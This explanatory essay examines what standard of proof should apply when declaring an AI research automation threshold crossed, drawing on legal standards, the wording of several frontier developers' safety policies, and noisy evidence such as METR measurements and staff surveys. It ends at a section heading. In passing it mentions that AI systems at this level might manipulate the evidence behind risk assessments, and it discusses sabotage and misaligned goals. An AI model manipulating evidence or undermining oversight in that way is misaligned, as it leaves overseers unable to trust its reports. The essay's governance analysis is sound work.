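# Standards of proof and default presumptions for declaring AI research automation thresholds crossed

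## What it means to declare a threshold crossed, and how proof is measured

An AI research automation threshold is a stated level of AI automation or acceleration of AI research at which extra duties or safeguards should begin. AI developers include such thresholds in their safety policies, and some proposed laws contain them too. They exist because AI can do a growing share of AI research. If AI systems write the code, run the experiments and suggest the ideas used to build their successors, progress could become too fast for the people who check its safety to keep up. Someone has to decide whether AI has reached the stated level, usually from evidence that is noisy, indirect and disputed.

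Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran into this difficulty in 2026. One form of its threshold begins at an acceleration factor of two, meaning that AI capabilities are advancing twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. In a risk report published in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in a fuller, private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In a separate analysis that ran to October, METR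 found that benchmark scores were rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and for most purposes that seems right. A news article can use a round figure. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But when a rule sets a threshold at two, rounding decides whether it has been crossed. Whoever applies the rule needs to know how sure they have to be, who has to convince them, and what happens if nobody can.

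### What a declaration sets off

The certifier is the company, outside evaluator or government body that decides whether AI has crossed a threshold. A declaration is the certifier's formal finding that it has. Anthropic is its own certifier. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its scaling policy, give final approval to the risk reports in which the company discusses whether its AI has crossed the thresholds.

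Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) explains why the company has this threshold. Faster AI research could advance AI capabilities so quickly that every other danger on Anthropic's list, from biological weapons to sabotage by AI systems, would develop very quickly too. On this reasoning the threshold is an early warning, and crossing it need not mean that any particular model is dangerous. Anthropic also expects that AI systems at this level might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The standards for judging evidence should therefore be settled before AI systems reach that level.

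The safeguards that Anthropic plans for this level are mostly security, monitoring and reporting measures. The company commits to completing ambitious research projects on defending itself against the world's best-resourced attackers. It plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. It also plans systematic alignment assessments, which test how a model tends to behave and whether it has dangerous dispositions, and published risk reports with outside review. Much of this can start before any declaration, but one duty depends directly on Anthropic concluding that a model has crossed the threshold. If it reaches that conclusion, and the public version of its risk report omits too much for readers to judge the report's conclusions, the company must put the report through a full external review.

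Delay used to be a more prominent consequence of declaring a threshold crossed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to promise that it will follow those recommendations on its own. It can still pause, but a declaration does not by itself halt development or deployment. A finding that leads to more logging and an outside review can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than one that halts a company's main business.

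### The vocabulary of proof

Law has the most developed vocabulary for decisions of this kind. Its term "standard of proof" means how confident the decider must be before making a finding. A driver will check the wheels on a mild suspicion that something is wrong, but will pay for a new engine only when nearly certain that the old one has failed.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of producing evidence is the duty to present enough evidence to make the question worth considering. For example, an employee who claims travel expenses must hand in some receipts before the accounts office will consider the claim. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decider, and the side that bears it loses if the decider remains unconvinced. If the receipts are so smudged that the office cannot tell whether the trip took place, the employee is not reimbursed.

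A presumption lets the decider treat one fact as established once someone has shown another. A rebuttable presumption holds unless the other side disproves it. For example, a library treats a book as lost once it is sixty days overdue, but drops the charge if the borrower returns it. An irrebuttable presumption holds whatever the evidence. A cinema, for instance, treats everyone under eighteen as too young for a certain film, even a seventeen-year-old who can show they are mature enough. Such a presumption is really a rule of conduct written as a rule of evidence. It is less accurate in individual cases but easy to apply, so someone drafting an AI threshold might want one if the real quantity is hard to measure.

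### The legal ladder

American law arranges its standards roughly as follows.

| Standard | Typical use | What the decider must believe | Agreed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A police officer briefly stops someone in the street | Specific facts, more than a hunch, point to wrongdoing | None |
| Preponderance of the evidence | A lawsuit over money | The claim is more likely true than not | Above 50% |
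| Clear and convincing evidence | Indefinite commitment to a mental hospital | The claim is well above "more likely than not" | None |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | No reasonable doubt about guilt remains | None |

Reasonable suspicion differs in kind from the other standards because it permits an investigation but never settles a case. Probable cause, which the police need for an arrest, is slightly higher and has no agreed number either. Lawyers sometimes attach figures to the higher standards, perhaps 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence and 90 or 95 percent for reasonable doubt, but these figures have no general authority. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970), Justice John Marshall Harlan called the phrases used for standards of proof "quantitatively imprecise". He also quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who said that nobody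 had yet found a way to measure the intensity of human belief.

Even if standards of proof are imprecise, the choice between them can decide a case. In *Winship*, a New York judge found that a twelve-year-old boy had taken $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The boy's lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove this beyond reasonable doubt. The judge agreed but still found against the boy, who faced up to six years in a training school, because the state's statute required only a preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court reversed the decision on the same evidence because it required proof beyond reasonable doubt.

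Under the preponderance standard, the decider must judge what most probably happened. Harlan also warns in his opinion that the standard is easily misread as an instruction to compare the amount of evidence on each side. A certifier who has eight indicators with values below 2 and three with values above it could make this mistake by counting them. Several of the eight might come from the same benchmark results, and one of the three might be stronger evidence than the rest combined.

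A company or legislature could set a more precise standard of proof for AI thresholds than the courts' vague ones by writing "at least 70 percent confident" into its rule. Anthropic's threshold includes no such percentage. Its wording refers to what the company determines, observes or expects, and to what is plausible.

### Two ways of being wrong

A certifier can declare a threshold crossed when AI has not crossed it (a false positive) or fail to declare it crossed when AI has (a false negative). Harlan drew the same distinction for trials, between convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one.

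| | AI has crossed the threshold | AI has not crossed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier declares it crossed | Correct: the safeguards begin when they should | False positive: the developer bears the cost of safeguards or delay too early |
| Certifier does not declare it crossed | False negative: research speeds up without the extra safeguards | Correct: work continues under the existing safeguards |

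A higher standard of proof reduces false positives but adds false negatives. Suppose a certifier faces 100 cases, and in each the evidence supports a 70 percent probability that AI has crossed the threshold. If those probabilities are accurate, AI has crossed it in 70 cases. A certifier who applies the preponderance standard declares the threshold crossed in all 100 cases, making 30 false positives and no false negatives. A certifier who requires 75 percent declares it crossed in none, making 70 false negatives and no false positives. The stricter certifier is wrong more than twice as often. The stricter standard can still be better if false positives do much more harm than false negatives, so the right standard depends on how much harm each error does.

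The U.S. Supreme Court made the same connection between standards and errors in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington's mother had asked a court to commit him indefinitely to a state mental hospital. He accepted that he was mentally ill but denied that there was a substantial basis for thinking him dangerous, and he wanted the state to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for a unanimous court that a standard of proof "serves to allocate the risk of error between the litigants". In a dispute over money, the two sides share that risk about equally. In a criminal trial, society bears almost all of it and accepts that some guilty people will go free.

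Burger rejected a preponderance of the evidence as too low a standard, because a wrongly committed person loses far more than the state loses from a wrongful release, and should not have to bear half the risk. He also rejected the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as too high. Whether somebody is dangerous depends on how psychiatrists interpret the facts, and psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard, which would leave people who needed treatment without it. Burger added that doctors, family and friends would have continuing opportunities to correct a mistaken commitment. The court chose the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, though it knew of no study comparing how juries apply the three and suspected that people understand this one least.

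The part about unmeetable standards applies most directly to AI research, because an acceleration factor is much more like a psychiatric diagnosis than a theft from a pocketbook. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence withheld from the public had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. If experts with that much access cannot agree on an interpretation, a certifier who waits for proof beyond reasonable doubt may wait until long after the acceleration has passed a factor of two. A certifier who demands near-certainty that AI has *not* crossed the threshold faces the same problem in reverse.

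It is harder to say which side should bear the risk of error. A false positive first harms the developer, while a false negative largely harms people outside the company. If the public stands to lose much more, Burger's reasoning seems to support a standard below preponderance, since the party with more at stake should not have to share the risk equally. Anthropic has an answer to this where the consequence is a pause. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. On that view, some false positives harm the public too. This is a serious objection to mandatory delay, but a weak one to logging or outside review, which do not let competitors get ahead.

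*Addington* also assumes a neutral judge, which a company's own policy lacks. When a developer certifies its own threshold, the people who decide work for the organisation that a false positive would harm, so a standard that divides the risk of error fairly before a neutral judge may not do so before them.

### Whether AI has crossed, whether anyone has proved it, and what to do meanwhile

Arguments about thresholds often treat three questions as one, though their answers can differ. The first is whether AI has in fact crossed the threshold, which doesn't depend on what anyone can show. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. "Plausible" is well short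 of a preponderance of the evidence, so Anthropic could have been either right or wrong in August.

Whether anyone has proved a crossing depends on the standard of proof, the evidence, and who can see that evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May, it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with sample size and framing problems. This criticism did not show that the conclusion was false, since a claim can be true without being proved. The same claim can also be proved to one audience but not to another. METR could share its broadest conclusions about Anthropic's acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outside readers can only decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

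In early November, there were two different public positions on whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Anthropic had stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. The two positions might reflect different beliefs about the pace of research, different readings of the policy, or different ideas of how sure one must be before declaring the threshold crossed. Readers can't tell which from the statements alone, because neither includes a standard of proof.

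A certifier can decide what to do in the meantime without settling the other questions. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Under the policy of the time, a crossing would have obliged the company to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already decided not to rely on its negative findings alone. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than that one, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 along with the finding. Much as a police officer may stop and question someone on reasonable suspicion,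 without proof, Anthropic let doubt trigger the less demanding safeguard even though it had formally found that the model did not cross the threshold.

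## What the wording of each threshold requires to be proved

A certifier must know what crossing a threshold means before deciding how sure to be that AI has crossed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define this differently. Anthropic's definition is the most detailed, and the company rewrote it twice between February and July 2026.

### Two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic treats the threshold as met if it determines either that its models could replace its whole research staff or that there has been a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automation.

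For substitution, the models would have to be able to do the work of every research scientist and research engineer at the company for no more than five times what those people cost. If they cost $400 million a year, the models would have to do all their work for $2 billion or less. Anthropic has to judge what would happen if it replaced these people, without having to replace them, and that judgment is hard to check by observation. The words "fully" and "entire" make the claim easy to rebut. If the models could do everything except choose which large training runs are worth paying for, the company would still need people to make that choice, and the threshold would not be met. This part of the text is not qualified by "plausibly" or "likely".

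The acceleration route has three requirements. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities advance, compared with the rate without much help from AI. It must be "plausible" that automation, rather than more staff, computing power or a general rise in productivity, accounts for a substantial part of this doubling. And the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

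### What counts as double

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate does much more than double the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a developer uses three times as much computing power each year and improves its algorithms enough to get three times as much from each unit of it. The combined gain is ninefold, equivalent to using nine times the computing power with the old algorithms. Two years at that pace give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a developer moving at double the rate makes that gain in one year. An 18-fold yearly gain is twice the ninefold gain but an acceleration factor of only about 1.3 (the logarithm of 18 divided by the logarithm of 9).

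Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the pace of progress. Suppose, using its figures, that AI tools double the pace at which algorithms improve but don't affect the supply of computing power. In one year algorithms improve ninefold and computing power still triples, so the combined gain is 27-fold, an acceleration factor of 1.5. To reach 81-fold, a factor of 2, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of improvement in one. Doubled productivity might not double the pace of algorithmic improvement either, since researchers also need scarce computing power for their experiments.

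To find a doubling, the certifier also needs a baseline to compare with the current pace. Anthropic requires a doubling against both the pace it would expect today if AI made no significant contribution to research and the fastest pace it has observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. The past pace is on record, but the pace without AI is an estimate of something that has not happened, so nobody can strictly observe a doubling against it. The text does not specify a measure of "aggregate capabilities", or whether the progress in question is Anthropic's own or the whole field's.

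### "Observe or expect", "plausible" and "seems likely"

Anthropic requires a different degree of confidence for each part of the acceleration route. "Plausible", which applies to the cause, is the weakest. Suppose the company sees a 30 percent chance that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and a 70 percent chance that extra computing power explains nearly all of it. Automation is then a plausible cause but not the likely one. The standard for whether the acceleration will continue is "seems likely", which most naturally means above 50 percent, so a 30 percent chance would not be enough.

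Anthropic's one-line summary of the route makes the standard of proof less clear, because it refers to acceleration for reasons that "likely" relate to automation. Under that wording, a 30 percent chance would not be enough to establish the cause either. The detailed conditions presumably take precedence, since the company writes that it would consider the acceleration to have occurred if they hold.

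"Observe or expect" allows a company to rely on a forecast instead of a measurement. A company that has measured an acceleration factor of 1.6 but forecasts 2.3 with its next model can conclude that the doubling threshold has been met. It is less clear how sure the forecaster must be, because "expect" has two meanings. In ordinary speech, to expect something is to think it will probably happen, but in statistics an expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance to a factor of 1.5 and a 40 percent chance to 3, a doubling is unlikely, yet the expected value is 2.1.

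The text also doesn't set a date by which the expected doubling must arrive. Read literally, it would cover a forecast for 2035 as well as one for next spring, and a company that had long predicted that research would be automated would have crossed its threshold on the day it adopted the wording. Anthropic presumably means a doubling that is expected soon, but a certifier has to decide how soon.

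### How the wording changed in 2026

In February, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers noticed that this could refer to either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress, which is the more demanding reading. In the example above, meeting that threshold requires an 81-fold gain, whereas doubling researchers' productivity might produce a gain of 27-fold or less.

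Besides settling this ambiguity, the April version added the substitution route and the words "observe or expect", and it replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the pace the company would expect without AI. For the continuation, it required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration. On its website, Anthropic described the update as minor and without significant effect on the policy's substance. In the policy's change log, it also called the changes mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that some changes to this threshold were substantive and said they brought it closer to what the company had intended.

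In July, Anthropic added the fastest past pace as a second baseline and changed "could lead" to "seems likely to lead". The company was responding in particular to a hypothetical case in which AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stays level or slows, perhaps because chips are scarce or researchers have already used up the easy ideas. The table shows how the second baseline changes the result, using invented figures in points per year on an index of AI capabilities.

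| Situation | Fastest past pace | Pace expected now without AI | Actual pace | Doubling under April text? | Doubling under July text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 10 | 4 | 10 | Yes: 2.5 times the pace without AI | No: same as the fastest past pace |
| Extra computing power speeds progress | 10 | 15 | 22 | No: about 1.5 times the pace without AI | No: 2.2 times the fastest past pace, but only 1.5 times the pace without AI |
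| AI speeds progress | 10 | 10 | 21 | Yes: 2.1 times | Yes: 2.1 times both |

Anthropic says this is because it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an increasing rate. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out AI's contribution, there may be a strong argument that progress will continue at its present pace. The company also admits that it has found this threshold hard to define in workable terms.

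### Whether a redefinition can do the work of a higher standard

Changing the wording of a claim can change a certifier's verdict on the same evidence, even under the same standard of proof. Suppose a certifier thinks it 65 percent likely that progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without AI, but only 40 percent likely that it is also at least twice the fastest past pace. Under the preponderance standard, the certifier would find a doubling on the April text but not on the July text. Keeping the April text and raising the standard to 70 percent would also lead to a finding of no doubling.

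The change from "could" to "seems likely" more directly raises the standard of proof for further acceleration. A certifier who sees a 30 percent chance of further acceleration can write that the trend "could" lead to it, but not that it "seems likely" to.

Still, adding a second baseline is not quite the same as demanding more confidence. A higher standard of proof makes every finding harder, whereas the second baseline matters only when the fastest past pace exceeds the pace expected without AI. One can also judge the second baseline on its merits by asking whether steady progress is dangerous in the way the threshold is meant to detect.

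Anthropic has a reasonable case here, since level progress does not speed up the other dangers on its list. But AI systems could take over much of the analysis behind its risk assessments even during a slowdown. The slowdown might also be temporary. If progress is level only because chips are scarce for a year, the pace could jump when the chips arrive, because AI's contribution will still be there. Anthropic's argument depends on other factors continuing to offset that contribution, which a certifier would have to check.

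The July revision took effect the month before Anthropic published the risk report that put its acceleration factor below two. The timing does not make the company's reason for the revision a bad one, but a developer that writes its own threshold and then certifies against it can make a crossing harder to find without announcing a stricter standard of proof. A simple remedy would be to publish the finding under both the old and new wording in the first report after a change, so that readers could see whether the revision changed the result.

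### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It then needs stronger security controls.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it is capable of fully automated AI research. The model can meet this threshold by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or by causing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, such as going from o1 to o3 in four weeks. The faster pace has to be sustainable for several months. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be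 adequate at that level.

OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator and the faster pace a lagging one. At four weeks per generation, a developer that waited three months to confirm the pace would have produced about three new generations of models, which would have taken more than a year at the 2024 rate. The superhuman agent could give earlier warning, but the framework does not define it. The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI needs to give a criterion if it means something different in kind from today's narrow superhuman performance. It also objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5.

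Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also separates faster research from full automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A system that could do all the work at four times the cost of the staff might therefore meet Anthropic's substitution test but probably not Google's.

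| | Anthropic: acceleration | OpenAI: Critical, by pace | Google DeepMind: acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in pace | 2 times | 5 times | "Substantially" faster |
| Baseline | Both the pace expected without AI and the fastest past pace | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
| How long it must last | Not stated | Several months | Not stated |
| Is a forecast enough? | Yes | No | No |
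| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial cause | The model causes the improvement | Use of the model results in the acceleration |

Suppose a developer has advanced at 2.5 times all of these baselines for six months, and automation is probably the reason. Anthropic would find that progress had at least doubled and that automation was a plausible cause, and would only have to judge whether the trend seemed likely to bring more acceleration. OpenAI would be only halfway to the pace its Critical threshold requires. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether 2.5 times is "substantially" faster, and it would be strange to answer no. OpenAI's test looks lax beside Anthropic's, but meeting it has a much heavier consequence, since an Anthropic declaration does not halt development.

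OpenAI gives no confidence level where it defines these thresholds or where it explains how it decides that a model has reached one. It starts with automated tests and chooses in advance which scores would suggest that a model *may* have reached a threshold. It wants these tests to have "high precision and high recall" (few false positives and few false negatives), but it doesn't give a figure for either or explain which matters more when they conflict. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research.

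OpenAI's published findings are no more exact. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it "now" believed its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, having earlier thought that it might. The change shows that OpenAI had become more confident, but not how confident it had to be to move from the first judgment to the second.

The wording of OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after Astra approached the Critical cybersecurity threshold. When OpenAI classified Astra in September, it still used the 2025 definition for cybersecurity.

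Google DeepMind's definitions and its account of risk assessment give no confidence level either. The company uses "alert thresholds" to flag models that may reach a level before their next full assessment, and it says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Google DeepMind does include a standard of proof in its level for stealth and situational awareness, which applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control. Its research levels include no such phrase, so a certifier has to guess whether a probable acceleration is enough to meet them.

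### Proving the parts and proving the whole

Even with a stated confidence level, a threshold with several parts would be ambiguous, because the level could apply to each part or to the whole claim. Suppose a certifier puts the probability of Anthropic's doubling at 0.5, of automation being a substantial cause at 0.9, and of the trend bringing further acceleration at 0.8. If the three are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the whole claim is probably false even though each part is at least as likely as not to be true.

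Legal theorists call this the conjunction problem. American judges commonly tell jurors to find for a plaintiff who has proved each element of a claim by a preponderance of the evidence. Strictly, that standard requires a probability slightly more than 0.5 for the doubling, but raising it to 0.51 only lifts the combined probability to 0.37. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used the problem in the 1970s to argue that legal proof does not follow the ordinary mathematics of probability.

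One reply accepts that the probabilities multiply and applies the standard of proof to the claim as a whole. Three independent and equally probable parts would then each need a probability of about 0.79 for their joint probability to reach 0.5. Critics object that this makes a claim with many elements harder to prove than a claim with few, even if the evidence on each element is equally good. But the claim with more elements asserts more and so can be false in more ways.

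Another reply is that the elements of a real claim are seldom independent. Anthropic's wording ties the continuation to the cause, since further acceleration has to seem likely *because* of what automation contributes. The certifier should therefore ask how probable the cause is given a doubling, and how probable the continuation is given both. If 0.9 and 0.8 are already those conditional probabilities, 0.36 is correct without assuming independence. If they are not, the probability of the whole claim could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. Dependence makes the problem smaller, but it can't bring the claim in this example to a preponderance, which requires more than 0.5, because the whole claim can't be more probable than the doubling alone.

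Cohen's solution was to measure support on a different scale, where a combined claim is as well supported as its weakest part. This matches the instruction to judge each element separately, but it can produce many errors. If a claim's three parts were independent and had probabilities of 0.51, 0.9 and 0.8, a certifier who approved every claim whose weakest part exceeded 0.5 would be wrong in about 63 of 100 such cases.

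The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that jurors compare whole explanations and choose the more plausible one, rather than assigning a probability to each element. Suppose the full automation story has a probability of 0.36. Its rivals are a real speed-up that falls short of double (0.30), no real speed-up (0.20), and a doubling without the required cause or continuation (0.14). The automation story is the best single explanation. But the certifier has to decide whether AI has crossed the threshold, and the probabilities of the three explanations in which it has not add up to 0.64. Comparing explanations probably describes well how people reason when they have no reliable numbers, but it is a less convincing way to decide a yes-or-no question when there are several ways for the answer to be no.

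The parts of Anthropic's threshold are mostly about the company's judgments. The text requires only that automation could plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling. A certifier who gives this a probability of 0.9 easily satisfies that part, and the 0.8 for the continuation easily satisfies "seems likely". On this reading, the probabilities don't need to be multiplied, and the result depends on whether a probability of 0.5 is enough to "expect" a doubling.

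This seems the more natural reading, and it can lead to a declaration on quite weak evidence. Suppose the company assigns a probability of 0.6 to the doubling, 0.3 to automation being the cause and 0.6 to further acceleration. It expects the doubling, finds automation a plausible cause and thinks further acceleration likely, so it can properly declare the threshold met. Yet if the three are independent, the probability that all are true is only about 0.11. That would be a poor basis for announcing that recursive self-improvement has begun, but it may be enough to justify keeping better logs and paying for an outside review.

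## How noisy the evidence is, and how to turn it into a probability

The 0.5 probability of a doubling in the last example was an assumption. A certifier has to estimate the probability from evidence, but nothing measures an acceleration factor directly. Anthropic and METR have relied on tests of what models can do, staff reports of how much AI helps, measurements of what people produce with AI, and trends in benchmark scores. All of these are noisy, and some are also biased in a predictable direction.

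### Tests that models have outgrown

In a task test, evaluators give a model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. A low score is good evidence that the model can't do the work, but a high score is harder to interpret because real research contains things the test leaves out. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test is saturated and can no longer measure improvement well. If one model passes 95 tasks out of 100 and its successor passes 98, the successor may be slightly better or much better, and one or two of the three extra passes may be luck.

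METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is very noisy. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) added longer tasks to its suite in January, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR still called such intervals "very wide". It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated how long the others would take.

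METR originally found that the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a 2.3-fold gap is more than eight months of progress. Six months of ordinary progress would multiply the time horizon by about 1.8, and six months at twice the pace would multiply it by about 3.3. The faster pace would put the time horizon only 1.8 times higher, so both results could fit inside one model's interval. A certifier would need several models, measured over a longer period, to tell whether the pace had doubled.

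Newer models have made the problem worse. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, that even the expanded suite was nearly saturated. Its interval for the stronger Claude Mythos Preview was again very wide, as expected when a model fails few of the tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

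The choice of tasks matters at least as much as their number. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a gap of about four times. A constant gap wouldn't affect an acceleration factor, which depends only on rates of growth. But if models improve faster on easily checked work than on other work, the factor depends on which tasks are used, and Anthropic's threshold doesn't specify them.

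### What staff report and what trials measure

Instead of testing the models, a developer can ask the people who use them. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about how far Claude Opus 4.6 could automate their work. METR found that the company had counted one missing response to a question as a negative answer. If the other 15 had all answered no and were a random sample of the research staff, the result would still be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with as many as 18 percent of the research staff disagreeing.

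METR objected to the coarse answer options as well as the sample and the framing, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's overall argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied heavily on other, unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

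METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, namely its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of public reports is weak evidence about what happens inside a company, so the conclusion has to depend mostly on METR's evaluations. METR recommended a better survey and indicators that give earlier warning.

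METR's distrust of self-reports goes back to its own trial in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but METR's *Progress Report* (2025) notes that the developers believed it had sped them up. The tools they used are long out of date, but the trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

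METR (2026) published later results in February. Among developers who had also taken part in the first study, AI now cut the time per task by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. The central estimate means they worked about 1.2 times as fast. For newly recruited developers the cut was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase, so neither result rules out zero effect.

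Both figures are probably too low. Some developers declined to join, or held back particular tasks, because they expected AI to make that work much faster and didn't want to do it without AI, so the trial lost the cases where AI helped most. Developers also began running several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to define. METR now considers the method unreliable. Self-reports may be biased upwards, so the true speed-up could be almost anywhere between the measured and self-reported figures.

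Self-reported speed-ups have meanwhile become very large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question a company survey on Claude Mythos used and how long people spent answering it, and asks Anthropic to say whether it takes the result seriously. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a 12-fold speed-up from internal models. METR (2026) has designed a larger, more detailed survey that asks in several ways about the value people produce with AI and also asks how they use it. This should reduce framing and sample-size problems, though respondents still have to imagine how they would have done without AI.

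Counting output avoids asking anyone's opinion. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is a big assumption. Kwa, a METR researcher, was giving a personal view that some colleagues reject. If coding took half of a researcher's time and nothing could speed up the other half, even instant coding would only double the useful output, so eight times the code would mean that most of the extra code added little. A commenter on Kwa's post described something like this in product work, where easier coding lets people test more ideas but they find good ones about as often as before.

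Even a perfect measure of productivity would not be an acceleration factor, because progress also depends on computing power. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' labour and experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, so algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of the speed-up in labour. Suppose computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, as in Anthropic's example, and AI does not affect the supply of computing power.

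| Speed-up in researchers' labour | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2.0 |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 |

The acceleration factor is above 2 if the 12-fold reports are accurate, but below 2 if staff overestimate their speed-up by a factor of two. Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining a doubling might take a labour speed-up of about tenfold. She finds the match with the staff's reports surprisingly good. The match gives some support for a doubling, but METR's trial gives little reason to trust self-reports to within a factor of two, and the model's assumptions are uncertain enough that the required speed-up could be much higher or lower.

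### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

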